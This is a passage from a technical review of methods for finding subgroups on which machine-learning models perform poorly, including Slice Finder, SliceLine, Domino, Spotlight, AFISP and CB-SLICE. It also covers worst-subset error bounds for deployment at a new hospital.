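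To keep the list short, Slice Finder never extends a slice that already qualifies, so it can miss the worst group. In the four-group example, "tested" has an error rate of 28% and an effect size of 0.74 by Slice Finder's formula. With a threshold of 0.4, the program would report "tested" but not "over 65 and tested", where the error rate is 40%.

### SliceLine

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, criticize this rule for hiding slices with large errors. Their program looks for the K slices with the highest scores, and a slice can score higher than the broader slice that contains it. The score is

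w × (slice's average loss / overall average loss − 1) − (1 − w) × (number of cases in the dataset / number in the slice − 1).

The weight w determines how much high loss counts relative to size. It was 0.95 in most of the experiments. With that weight, "over 65 and tested" scores 4.8, "tested" 3.4 and "over 65" 0.5, so the worst group ranks first.

SliceLine is guaranteed to find the K best slices without scoring every possible slice. Adding a condition to a slice can only remove cases and errors, so the slice's size and total loss set an upper limit on the score of any slice made by adding conditions to it. If that limit is zero or less, or below the K-th best score so far, the program skips all of those slices. It also skips slices below a minimum size, by default 1% of the dataset or 32 cases, whichever is larger.

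Pruning worked well on a dataset of 192 million rows from the advertising company Criteo. Only 209 of its 75.6 million feature values were common enough to keep. The search had 1,209 candidates with two features and 13,248 with six, and took 42 minutes on a cluster of computers. Pruning was less effective on three other datasets with very many features or strong correlations, and Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four features there.

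The score also excludes groups that contain too small a share of the errors. By the formula, a slice can score above zero only if it contains more than (1 − w)/w of the model's errors. With w = 0.95, this is about 5%, so SliceLine can't report a group with 3% of the errors, however badly the model does on it. The documentation of a Python version, SliceLine's *Slicefinder*, gives a default weight of 0.6, which requires a slice to contain more than two-thirds of the errors. No single group in the four-group example would qualify unless the weight were raised. At w = 0.5, the default in the original paper's pseudocode, no slice can score above zero.

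Other searches give up the guarantee to save time. For example, the search in *AutoSlicer* (2022) keeps a queue of slices ordered by p-value and stops extending them once it has a set number of new candidates.

### Trimming a box

Two older methods build a group step by step instead of listing candidates. *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data* (Friedman and Fisher, 1999) introduced the patient rule induction method, which looks for regions where an outcome is unusually high. An evaluator can use the model's loss as the outcome.

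The method starts with a box that contains all the cases and repeatedly trims a small fraction from one of its edges, such as the youngest patients or those with the highest blood pressure. Each time, it makes the cut that leaves the highest average outcome among the remaining cases. It can also add small fractions back, and it looks for boxes above a minimum size (Ott and Hapfelmeier, 2017).

It is "patient" because each cut removes little of the data. If every cut removes 5% of the remaining patients, it takes 63 cuts to get from 10,000 patients to about 400, whereas a decision tree that halves the data each time needs five. An early mistake therefore does less damage. The boundaries are also flexible. If a model fails on patients aged 25 to 35, a search that sorts ages into the twenties and thirties splits the failing group in two and mixes each half with other patients, but a box can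 cover just that range.

This advantage largely disappears with yes-or-no features, which make up most of the hospital data. In the four-group example, removing everyone who hasn't had the test discards 90% of the patients in one step. The method can also perform poorly when a dataset has many features and several separate failing groups.

### Scanning for biased predictions

Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, search for groups whose predicted probabilities are systematically too low or too high. For case i, let pᵢ be the predicted probability of an event, and let yᵢ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. To look for predictions that are too low, they suppose that the true odds in a group S are q times the predicted odds, with q above 1. The group's score measures how much better this fits the outcomes than the original predictions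 do:

score(S) = maximum over q of { log(q) × Σ yᵢ − Σ log(1 − pᵢ + q pᵢ) }

Both sums cover the cases in S, so a group can score highly because the bias is strong or because many cases share it.

A group can include several values of the same feature, such as patients admitted in spring or summer. A feature with five values has 31 possible non-empty sets of values, so four such features define 31⁴ = 923,521 groups. Limiting each feature to a single value or leaving it out gives only 1,295 slices.

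The scan avoids checking all these groups by optimizing one feature at a time. With the other features and q fixed, each value of the feature adds a positive or negative amount to the score, so the best set contains exactly the values with positive amounts. A value's amount is positive only when q is between 1 and some upper limit. Sorting the values by this limit leaves at most five sets to compare instead of 31. The scan then moves to the next feature and continues until the score stops improving. It may miss the best group overall, because reaching that group might require changing two features at once. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) uses a similar shortcut in a later method, Conditional Bias Scan.

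To test significance, Zhang and Neill simulate outcomes as if the model's predictions were correct, then compare the real data's highest score with the highest scores in the simulated data. Unlike AFISP's tests, this accounts for the search itself.

They applied the scan to data on 6,172 people scored by COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. After adjusting the predictions for prior offences, they found that men under 25 had a predicted reoffending rate of 50% and an actual rate of 60%. The scan also picked out 202 women charged with misdemeanours whose COMPAS scores were 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. Their predicted rate was 38% and their actual rate was 21% (p = 0.035). Those five scores have no obvious connection, so part of this group's definition may reflect chance. When the team held out half of the data in several datasets, the biases they had found in the other half were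 in the same direction in the held-out half, but smaller.

A group with unbiased predictions can still have a high loss. If a model gives everyone in a group a 50% risk and half of them reoffend, the predictions are right on average but don't distinguish those who will reoffend from those who won't. Zhang and Neill therefore also describe a version of the scan that searches for groups with more classification errors than the predictions imply.

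### Comparing 748 slices with 13 groups

Subbaswamy and colleagues ran Slice Finder on the hospital model with a minimum slice size of 400 patients and a minimum effect size of 0.4. Few of the 748 slices it flagged are likely to be due to chance. Random variation typically shifts the effect size in a slice of 400 patients by only about 0.05, so the 0.4 minimum is roughly eight standard errors above zero.

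The study reports that the 748 slices include all 13 AFISP groups. This can't be correct with its stated settings, because two of the groups are too small. One of the two groups labelled "nonspecific lung disease and hypoxemia" has 310 patients, and "sepsis and acute respiratory failure" has 306. One passage gives the size of the evaluation dataset as about 68,000 people instead of 60,998, but even then, at the same prevalence, both groups would have fewer than 350 patients.

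The discrepancy matters because these groups have the second- and third-lowest AUROCs of the 13. Slice Finder could still have flagged many of the same patients under "sepsis" or "acute respiratory failure", but the model does considerably better on those broader groups, so the problem would have looked much milder.

The claim also conflicts with Slice Finder's rule against extending slices that already qualify. Six of the 13 groups are another group on the list with a feature added, such as "sepsis and anemia" and "sepsis". If Slice Finder had reported "sepsis", it would have left out "sepsis and anemia". The team probably tested every slice separately without applying this rule.

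Testing every slice separately would also explain much of the redundancy. With 263 feature values, a failing condition such as sepsis can appear in up to 261 pairs, including uninformative ones like "sepsis and no prostate cancer". Three failing conditions could produce more than 748 slices this way, though the minimum slice size would remove some.

To see whether AFISP had missed anything important, Subbaswamy and colleagues plotted each group as a point or arrow on a two-dimensional map, based on which patients it contained and how they related to the model's loss. Most of the 748 slices lay in nearly the same direction as at least one AFISP group. This is fairly weak evidence of coverage, because the method places groups with high losses on the same side of the map, and 13 arrows can cover most of the directions there. Counting how many patients in each slice also belong to an AFISP group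 would be a more direct check.

Some slices didn't resemble any of the 13 groups. The study plays these down because their AUROCs were about 0.9 or higher. But any with an AUROC below the team's own threshold of 0.944 are failures that AFISP missed.

### A test with a known failing group

Nobody knows the full list of failing groups in the hospital data, so Subbaswamy and colleagues also ran a simulation with a failing group they had created. They generated cases with ten yes-or-no features and trained a logistic regression model, which suited the data exactly. They then chose a group defined by two features in an evaluation dataset of 10,000 cases and flipped each label in that group with 50% probability.

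The study reports that Slice Finder found the group in 94.6% of 50 trials and AFISP in 83.4%, with a p-value of 0.073 for the difference. These percentages can't be the raw success rates, since 50 trials can only give multiples of 2%. They match the midpoints of the 95% confidence intervals for 49 and 43 successes, so the actual rates were apparently 98% and 86%. Standard tests on these counts give p-values from about 0.03 to 0.07, which is moderate evidence that Slice Finder does better on this task.

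The task was much easier than finding the hospital groups. The failing group made up 25% of the data, or about 2,500 cases, while the largest AFISP group was 5% of the hospital data. If two independent traits each affect 10% of patients, about 100 patients in 10,000 will have both. The search also had only 200 slices with one or two features to consider, and one deliberately created failure to find.

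Flipping labels at random is an unusual way to create a failure. It makes the answers in the group unpredictable, so every model has an error rate of 50% there. A real model may fail because it has learned the wrong pattern for a group whose outcomes are predictable, and the simulation doesn't show whether either method would find such a group. Chung and colleagues used the same kind of label flipping in their tests, but they also measured how many of the cases in the reported slices belonged to the planted groups. The AFISP simulation reports only whether each method found the group, not how many false alarms it raised.

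### Running time

Subbaswamy and colleagues also timed both programs on simulated data with 25 to 5,000 features, using a server with 64 processor cores. Slice Finder slowed down much more than AFISP as the number of features grew. Going from 25 to 5,000 features multiplies the number of slices with up to two features by 40,000, but AFISP doesn't have to test each combination.

However, the study didn't time SliceLine, although it cites the SliceLine paper. Each simulated feature also split the cases roughly in half, so a combination of six features still contains about 1.6% of the cases. Pruning groups smaller than 1% would therefore exclude almost nothing until a seventh feature was added. In hospital data, many diagnoses are rare, and a program that prunes by size could discard most combinations of them early. The result shows that AFISP scales better than Slice Finder, but a newer exhaustive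 search might narrow the gap on real data.

Recent work on slice finding doesn't always include this comparison. For instance, *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) searches for slices of software-repair tasks on which an AI agent mostly succeeds or mostly fails. Its evolutionary search, which repeatedly modifies and selects candidate slices, produced more consistent slices than two clustering methods, but it had an advantage on that measure because it optimizes consistency directly. This evaluation also didn't include exhaustive search or AFISP.

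### Choosing between the methods

In a safety review, missing a group can be worse than having a long list to check, so it makes sense to test every slice defined by one or two features when the number of slices is manageable. The minimum size should be small enough to include the rare groups that matter, though small slices need stricter tests. The Python version of SliceLine uses a minimum of ten. In a slice of ten patients, the average loss typically varies by about 0.3 standard deviations by chance, so the worst of thousands of such slices will look bad even if the model has no real weakness there.

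Someone then has to read the results, which would take about 62 hours for 748 slices at five minutes each. Merging slices that contain mostly the same patients would save much of this time. Merging would be better than discarding every slice inside a broader failing one, because the model may do worst on the narrower slice. For a first look at a model, or for a dataset with thousands of features, AFISP's shorter list is more practical, as long as readers don't treat it as complete.

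An evaluator can also use the worst-performing subset to check whether a search has gone far enough, because the subset's expected loss is an upper limit for every slice of the same size or larger. In the four-group example, "over 65 and tested" has the same error rate as the worst 4%, so adding more conditions from the same features can't reveal a worse group of that size or larger. If the subset's loss is well above that of every slice of similar size that the search found, the search may need to combine more conditions. With real data, a poor loss model can make the estimated limit too low.

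## How are failing groups found in images and text?

AFISP and exhaustive searches such as SliceLine need a table of features, such as each patient's age and diagnoses. Images and text don't come with one. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is about 150,000 numbers, and a rule such as "pixel 40,212 is dark" doesn't describe a kind of photograph. Rules about individual words have a similar problem, because two sentences can express the same complaint without sharing a word. Evaluators can add recorded information, such as the type of scanner, to W, but the trait that matters may be visible only in the image, as chest drains often are.

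Most methods for images and text therefore start from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred, that a neural network computes from an input. Similar inputs tend to get similar numbers, so if we treat embeddings as points in space, the distance between two points roughly measures how alike the inputs are. We can take embeddings from the last hidden layer of the model being evaluated or from a separate network. CLIP, the network trained on pairs of images and text, computes embeddings for both and places a photograph of a snowy road near the phrase "a snowy road".

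The most direct approach is to use the embedding as W. A loss model then predicts each image's loss from its embedding, and the evaluator selects the fraction α of images with the highest predicted loss. But the selected images may show several unrelated problems, and a rule based on individual numbers in the embedding would not explain any of them. Slice discovery methods instead look for groups of similar cases, so that a person can examine each group and describe what its members share.

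### Searching for a compact region

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search for one compact region of the embedding space where the model's average loss is as high as possible. They use the last hidden layer of the model under evaluation. The region is a ball, and a case's weight k falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the edge:

k = max(1 − τ × (distance from the centre)², 0)

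A larger τ makes the ball smaller. The search chooses the centre and τ to maximise the weighted average loss:

Σ kᵢℓᵢ / Σ kᵢ, subject to Σ kᵢ ≥ S.

Here ℓᵢ is the observed loss of case i. Without the minimum total weight, S, the ball could shrink onto a few badly misclassified cases. The search begins with a ball around the whole dataset, then moves and shrinks it in 5,000 small steps. To find another region, the search reduces each case's loss in proportion to that case's weight in the first region, then starts again.

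The team tried values of S from 0.1% to 10% of the dataset. The smallest regions had no visible theme and the largest included too much, so they chose 2% for images and 5% for other data.

A spotlight resembles a worst-performing subset because both are chosen to maximise average loss over a minimum amount of data. The spotlight's minimum size S, as a share of the dataset, corresponds to α. But a spotlight must be a single round region of the embedding space, while the members of a worst-performing subset can lie anywhere in it. Suppose two unrelated kinds of photograph each make up 2% of a dataset and have a 50% error rate, while all other photographs have a 5% error rate. The worst 4% consists of both kinds, so its error rate is 50%. A spotlight of the same size around one kind must include an equal number of neighbouring photographs, which lowers its error rate to about 27.5%. With a minimum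 size of 2%, the search could find one kind first and the other on its second run.

Spotlight also averages the observed losses of neighbouring cases instead of using a loss model. This serves a similar purpose, because a single mislabelled case usually has neighbours that the model classifies correctly. Averaging helped when d'Eon and colleagues tested a model that classifies Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Almost all the reviews with the highest individual losses were mislabelled. One called a CD a waste of money but had a rating of four or five stars. The first spotlight, by contrast, contained reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative because its training data for this task was in English. The second contained long-winded reviews of novels, and the third contained reviews that mentioned customer service, such as product returns.

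In a test on a model that classifies faces by gender, the five spotlights contained side views, young children, shadowed or obscured faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The search had no access to labels for age or race, but the team used them afterwards to confirm the pattern. The results on 6,000 chest X-rays were less convincing. Two spotlights had recognisable themes (a letter "R" at the side of the image, and very high contrast), but both themes were also easy to see among the X-rays with the highest individual losses. The team had no expertise in radiology and couldn't tell what the images in each of the other spotlights had in common.

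The model's own embedding may not group its failures together when the model relies on a misleading clue. In Waterbirds, a standard test dataset, most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water, so a model can do well by recognising backgrounds. Its embedding may then record little about the birds. If so, landbirds on water, which the model misclassifies, will lie among the waterbirds on water, which it classifies correctly, so no compact region will consist mainly of failures. d'Eon and colleagues anticipated this problem but didn't test it.

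### Clustering images together with errors

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, take embeddings from CLIP or a similar network and use the model's errors to help form the groups. Their method has three steps:

1. Compute an embedding for each case.
2. Divide the cases into clusters whose members have similar embeddings, correct labels and predictions.
3. Find a phrase that describes each cluster.

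In the second step, each cluster j has a typical location in the embedding space, a mix of correct labels and a mix of predictions. Domino adjusts these until the clusters fit the data as well as possible. It measures the fit for one case by

Σⱼ P(j) × P(embedding | j) × [P(label | j) × P(prediction | j)]^γ

and maximises the sum of the logarithms over all cases. The number γ controls how much labels and predictions count. At γ = 0, Domino groups images by appearance alone. At very high values, it mostly separates correct positives, correct negatives, false alarms and misses. In between, one cluster might consist of similar-looking X-rays that show a collapsed lung and that the model classified as healthy.

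In the third step, Domino averages the embeddings in a cluster and subtracts the average embedding of the cluster's most common class. It then compares the remainder with the embeddings of thousands of phrases and chooses the best match. For example, if a cluster contains photographs of cars at night, subtracting the average embedding of car photographs should leave a remainder that mostly represents night.

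Domino divides the whole dataset into clusters, including some on which the model does well, and the evaluator has to pick out the bad ones. It differs from the worst-performing subset more than Spotlight does: it has no subset fraction and doesn't maximise the loss. Domino also forms its clusters partly from each case's own label and prediction, so a cluster's high error rate can partly result from how Domino formed it. Cross-fitting avoids this problem for the worst-performing subset.

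To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a model and at least one known failing group. They used photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Some groups were rare in the training data, some lacked a clue that usually accompanied the correct answer, and some had many wrong labels. Domino identified the known groups in 36% of the settings, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. For photographs, the first phrase it chose was the group's name or a synonym for 35% to 41% of the groups, depending on the type of failure.

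The choice of embedding had a large effect on Precision@10, the main measure, which is the share of a slice's ten most typical members that belong to the known group. In photographs with trained models, CLIP scored nearly 15 percentage points higher than the model's own last layer, but no higher than BiT, a network trained on images alone. The gap between CLIP and the model's own layer was much smaller when the failures came from a misleading clue, probably because a model that relies on a clue has to represent it. Domino's clustering also lost its advantage on these failures, where sorting the photographs by their correct label and prediction worked better. That makes sense if nearly all the misses have the same cause.

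Even the best method missed most of the known groups. The scoring was also generous, because it compared each known group with the slice that matched it best. An evaluator who doesn't already know the groups has to work out which slice to look at.

### Clusters in medical images

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues applied a simpler version of Domino to chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. They left the correct labels out of the clustering so that a hospital could also sort new, unlabelled images into the clusters. They formed 15 clusters from one set of images and measured performance on another.

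Researchers first added two artificial marks to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and a set of bright vertical lines. Both marks were more common on images with the disease. The researchers treated the lines as the known mark, but comparing performance on images with and without them missed most of the gap caused by the tag. The algorithm had no labels for either mark, yet the clusters that best matched the true groups had accuracies close to those of the groups themselves.

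On unaltered X-rays, as in the same team's 2026 study, accuracy varied more across the clusters than across groups defined by recorded attributes. The clusters didn't correspond to age, sex or ethnicity, but in the skin images they did correspond to lesion size and colour. CLIP, trained on ordinary images, worked about as well as a version trained on biomedical ones.

The most extreme cluster contained 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, and the model classified only 5% of them correctly. That is about 37 of 738 lesions, so the model must have classified at least 680 of the benign ones as malignant. If it had classified every lesion in the cluster as malignant, its accuracy would have been 2%. The clustering gave the model's predictions a high weight (γ = 50), so it probably grouped these lesions because the model had classified them as malignant, and they may not be a kind of lesion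 that the model cannot handle. Malignant lesions are rare in this dataset, and most positive predictions will be wrong when a disease is rare. To find out whether the model fails on a kind of lesion, the evaluator would have to include similar-looking lesions that the model correctly classified as benign.

### Building the groups from named concepts

Domino's phrases come from a separate network, so they may describe the images correctly without identifying the cause of the errors. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using a model that predicts in two stages. The first stage predicts readable concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and the second predicts the class from those concepts alone. A wrong answer must therefore come from a wrong concept or from the way the second stage combines the concepts.

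CB-SLICE first measures how much the class prediction would change if each concept were set to present or absent, and keeps the most influential concepts for each class. It then clusters the misclassified images by their scores on these concepts, favouring clusters whose members share both the true concepts and the predicted ones. Finally, it describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect which images belong to it.

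In one Waterbirds cluster, the model misclassified landbirds as waterbirds. The water background only partly explains these errors, because the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. In this cluster, it also wrongly predicted "medium size", a concept that belongs to waterbirds in about 94% of cases. Other clusters need a different repair because the model predicted all the listed concepts correctly and got only the final class wrong. This typically happens when a combination of concepts is rare in the training data.

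The table below gives Precision@10 when the team trained both stages of the model together. The known failing groups were birds on the wrong background, blond men and women with heavy makeup, cats outdoors and dogs indoors, and two unusual kinds of digit pair.

| Dataset | Spotlight | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds) | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
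| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 0.05 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

CB-SLICE had two advantages in this comparison. It used only misclassified images, where the failing groups are much more common than in the full dataset, so even a random choice would score better. Its concepts also included the traits that defined most of the failing groups, such as the background, blond hair and makeup. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on complete and accurate concepts. A failure that no concept describes may remain hidden, which is the same problem people face when choosing W.

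Each slice contains only errors, so its error rate is 100%. It shows what those errors have in common, but not how often the model is right about other images with the same traits.

### Do people draw the right conclusions?

Someone who describes a slice is making a claim about the whole group that fits the description, and most of that group may not be in the slice. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether such claims are true in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* Their 15 participants were computer science students who had taken graduate-level courses or had practical experience in machine learning or computer vision.

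The team trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, each produced four slices per object, 40 in total. Like Domino, PlaneSpot clusters embeddings together with errors, but it uses a different embedding and clustering algorithm. For comparison, the team made 20 more slices by randomly choosing photographs in which the network had missed the object.

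Each participant looked at 12 slices without knowing how the team had made them, and three participants looked at each slice. For each slice, they saw 20 photographs with the model's errors marked and described a group on which they thought the model underperformed. They then selected the photographs that matched their description and rated how hard the description was to write. This produced 180 descriptions.

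To check a description, the researchers searched for up to 40 photographs that fitted it and measured the network's accuracy on them. They counted the description as correct if this accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than the network's accuracy on that kind of object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 descriptions, of which 70 (51%) were correct.

| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Average number of matching photographs, out of 20 |
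|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Participants found slices from both Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random errors, but only Domino's slices led to significantly more correct descriptions. PlaneSpot's slices looked just as coherent as Domino's, but about half of the conclusions people drew from them were wrong.

Descriptions that matched more of the photographs were no more likely to be correct. For the algorithms' slices, the correlation between the number of matching photographs and correctness was 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among descriptions of these slices, 60% of those that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct, compared with 61% overall.

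For example, suppose a network misses the giraffe in 20% of giraffe photographs, with or without trees. If 500 photographs show giraffes among trees, it misses 100 of them. An algorithm that groups photographs by both appearance and error can return 20 of those 100 as a slice. Everyone will describe the slice as "giraffes among trees", which fits all 20 photographs, and the network missed the giraffe in each one. But its accuracy on all 500 photographs is 80%, the same as on photographs without trees. Johnson and colleagues suspect that such unrepresentative samples explain their result, since the algorithms search for slices with many errors.

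Participants often disagreed about what a slice showed. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices, such as one they described as broccoli on pizza. For 30%, they gave three different descriptions. One person's description of a slice is therefore only one of several possible hypotheses.

The study was small, with 40 to 51 usable descriptions per method. The 20-point standard was also strict, so a description of a group with a 15-point gap counted as wrong, even though an evaluator might want to know about that group. Domino was still significantly better than random errors at other thresholds. The photographs used to check the descriptions appear to come from the test set that the algorithms had searched. Some may therefore have been in the slices themselves, which would make the descriptions look more accurate than they were.

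AFISP reduces the problem by measuring performance on everyone who meets a rule's condition, whether they are inside or outside the worst-performing subset. An evaluator can do the same with images by collecting new images that fit the description, including those the model classifies correctly.

### Starting with the description

In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues write descriptions first and then test them on the data, reversing the usual order. Their method is for object detection and for segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to an object. A model doing these tasks can be right about one object and wrong about another in the same image, so labelling whole images as errors would mix correct and incorrect predictions.

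A large language model first lists conditions likely to cause errors, such as "bicycle at night". A second model, which processes both images and text, describes regions of sample images, and the language model turns recurring details into more conditions. The second model then scores every object from 0 to 1 on how well it fits each condition. If a condition identifies a real weakness, errors should become more common as the score rises.

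To test a description, the method takes the objects with scores above 0.5, sorts them by score, and fits a straight line to the errors within a sliding window. It keeps the description if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. The scoring includes objects that the detector got right, so a description like "giraffes among trees" should fail the test unless trees make errors more likely.

To evaluate GH-ESD, the team collected errors from several models on about 12,000 images. Three researchers defined 21 failing groups for detection and 21 for segmentation, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to them. On the detection groups, GH-ESD had a Precision@10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, a method that describes objects with combinations of tags. GH-ESD's 102 descriptions covered 90% of the groups, as judged by a language model, while HiBug2's 3,666 combinations covered 71%. Relations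 between objects are difficult to describe with tags, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person or a dumpster that looks like a truck.

GH-ESD's performance came mostly from the descriptions based on general knowledge, which scored 0.62 when used alone, compared with 0.21 for those derived from the images. The method therefore resembles disaggregated reporting with a much longer list of groups, written by a language model instead of the evaluator. It could miss a failure that neither general knowledge nor the sample images suggest.

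The benchmark probably also makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in practice. Zhang and colleagues removed all errors outside the defined groups by replacing the models' predictions for those objects with the correct answers. In real data, scattered errors could easily produce a steep slope in one of many small windows by chance. The team also tried a version that requires a strong and statistically significant correlation between score and error. It performed about as well as the original and seems safer for real data.

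To test whether a discovered group could help improve a model, researchers trained a detector further on photographs of bicycles, giving extra weight to bicycles partly hidden by people. Its average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after the same kind of training without the extra weight.

The study's results for older methods differ from those of Konforti and colleagues. Domino's Precision@10 on Waterbirds is 1.00 in one paper and between 0.53 and 0.72 in the other. One likely reason is that Konforti's team drew the validation images from the training data, where birds on the wrong background are rarer than in the official validation set. Scores from different papers are therefore a poor basis for choosing between methods, even when the dataset has the same name.

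### Uneven results within language-model benchmarks

A language model benchmark usually gives one accuracy figure for questions on many subjects. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) studied how well this figure represents the parts of a benchmark. They tested 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each model, they grouped questions on which it produced similar probabilities for the next words, which gave 2 to 20 groups per benchmark.

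They then calculated a measure called Harmony. For an area that contains a share w of the questions and on which the model's accuracy is a, they compute

w × exp(−((a − overall accuracy)/b)²)

where b depends on how much accuracy typically varies between areas. They rescale these values to add up to 1 and calculate their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Harmony is the entropy divided by its maximum, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

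Benchmarks with a lower average Harmony also varied more in Harmony from model to model (the average and the variance had a correlation of −0.79). The team then shrank overrepresented areas by removing questions that were very similar to others. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, stayed fairly stable, while accuracy on PubMedQA, which covers medical research, shifted substantially and often by a statistically significant amount. However, the team removed more questions from benchmarks with low Harmony, which would tend to cause larger shifts there anyway.

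Harmony itself is not a reliable sign of a weak area. The table applies the formula to three imaginary benchmarks.

| Areas in the benchmark | Accuracy | Harmony |
|---|---|---|
| Three, with 80%, 10% and 10% of the questions | 70% on each | 0.58 |
| Four of equal size | 90% on three, 30% on one | 0.79 |
| Two of equal size | 90% on one, 50% on the other | 1.00 |

The first model has no weak area, but its Harmony is the lowest because the areas differ in size. The third model does much worse on half of the questions, but has perfect Harmony because both areas are equally far from the average. Uzunoğlu and colleagues intend Harmony to show whether an average is representative, and say it depends on both the sizes of the areas and the model's accuracy on them. For discovering failures, the accuracies of the individual areas are more useful. An evaluator could rank the areas from worst to best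 and combine them, starting with the worst, until they contain a fraction α of the questions. This would give a worst-performing subset with the area as W.

### Comparing language models word by word

An average can also hide differences between two models. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) looks for kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. It uses about 80 million words from websites, books, scientific papers, code and encyclopedia articles. For each word, it combines an embedding of the word in its context with the probabilities the two models gave that word.

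They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each of these lists of numbers from a few active features out of a large set. It had 3,000 features, about 50 of which were active for an average word. Unlike clusters, features can overlap, so a word can belong to several groups. For each feature, the team took up to 50 of the words that activated it most strongly and kept the feature if the two models' probabilities for those words differed enough. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then wrote a label for the group and checked it, and the researchers corrected or discarded labels that didn't fit.

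Perplexity, a measure of overall performance, is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the words that actually occur. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had a perplexity of 9.9 per word, and the version trained further for conversation had 13.9. Although the conversational version was clearly worse by this average, BehaviorBox found features related to dialogue on which models trained for conversation did better. It also found that larger models were better at predicting archaic spelling and vernacular. Other groups were as narrow as the word "were" in phrases like "if you were".

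The labels need the same check as descriptions of image slices. The probabilities made up 70% of the magnitude of the autoencoder's input, so a word can enter a group partly because one model happened to predict it better. Testing both models on new text that fits the label would show whether the difference holds for that kind of text in general.

A worst-performing subset depends on one model's loss, while BehaviorBox selects groups by the difference in how well two models predict them. Its results would not include a kind of text that both models predict equally badly.

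## Does performance on the worst subset predict performance in a new setting?

The error rate on the worst-performing subset can serve as an upper limit on a model's error rate somewhere new, such as another hospital. For the limit at a given subset fraction α to hold, the new setting has to meet three conditions:

1. No kind of case, as defined by W, is more than 1/α times as common there as in the evaluation dataset.
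2. The model's average loss on each kind of case is the same in both places.
3. If the evaluator held some variables Z fixed, their distribution is the same in both places. The first condition then applies separately within each value of Z.

In the four-group example, suppose the model moves to a city hospital with twice the share of patients in groups A and B, or to a rural hospital with twice the share in group C.

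| Hospital | A (40% error rate) | B (20%) | C (5%) | D (2%) | Upper limit | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4% | 6% | 30% | 60% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| City | 8% | 12% | 30% | 50% | 9% | 8.1% |
| Rural | 2.3% | 3.4% | 60% | 34.3% | 9% | 5.3% |

The largest increase at both new hospitals is twofold, so neither hospital's error rate can exceed 9%, the error rate on the worst 50% of the original patients. The city hospital's error rate is close to this limit. The rural hospital's error rate is lower than the original hospital's, as in the earlier calculation for group C.

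An evaluator who knows the new hospital's mix of patients can forecast the model's error rate there, rather than only set an upper limit on it. Multiplying each group's share of patients at the city hospital by its original error rate and adding the results gives a forecast of 8.1%, without any diagnoses from that hospital. The upper limit is more useful when nobody knows the new mix, or when the model will be used at many different hospitals.

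The same calculation helps explain a disappointing result. If the city hospital measured an error rate of 10%, the changed mix would account for 2.6 points of the 4.5-point rise. The other 1.9 points would come from the model doing worse on the same kinds of patients. The error rate could exceed the 9% limit because the second condition would no longer hold.

Some evidence from image classification suggests that a change in the mix of cases is often important. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) gives each image a confusion score, calculated from a model's output probabilities. Images with higher scores had higher error rates, and new datasets contained more of these images, which the paper identifies as a major source of the drop in accuracy. However, a new camera could raise the score of a familiar kind of image, so the score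 can't fully separate a change in the mix from worse performance on the same kinds of case.

The limit can be far above the average loss. In the warfarin study, the loss on the worst 5% of patients was six times the average. Li and colleagues measured loss as the squared error in the square root of the dose, so the typical error in that square root was about 2.4 times as large. W contained all of the models' inputs, so the sixfold loss is an upper limit for any clinic where no kind of patient is more than 20 times as common as in the study, as long as patients with the same inputs still need the same doses. The study didn't test the models at a new clinic, so it doesn't show whether the loss at a real one would come near this limit.

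### The test at Hospital B

In the sepsis study, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria compared the limit with a result from another hospital. They trained a random forest on emergency-department visits to Hospital A and evaluated it on 10,000 other patients from there. They then applied it to data from Hospital B, which is in the same network and had 96,574 visits. Doctors ordered a lactate test, a blood test that helps assess sepsis, for 11% of patients at Hospital A and 23% at Hospital B.

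Testing became more common in the worst-performing subset as the subset shrank, with age, sex and the presence of sepsis held fixed, and reached 23% at α = 0.39. The team therefore expected accuracy at Hospital B to be no lower than the estimate for that subset. The model was less accurate at Hospital B than at Hospital A, and its accuracy at Hospital B was close to the estimate, well within the 95% confidence interval.

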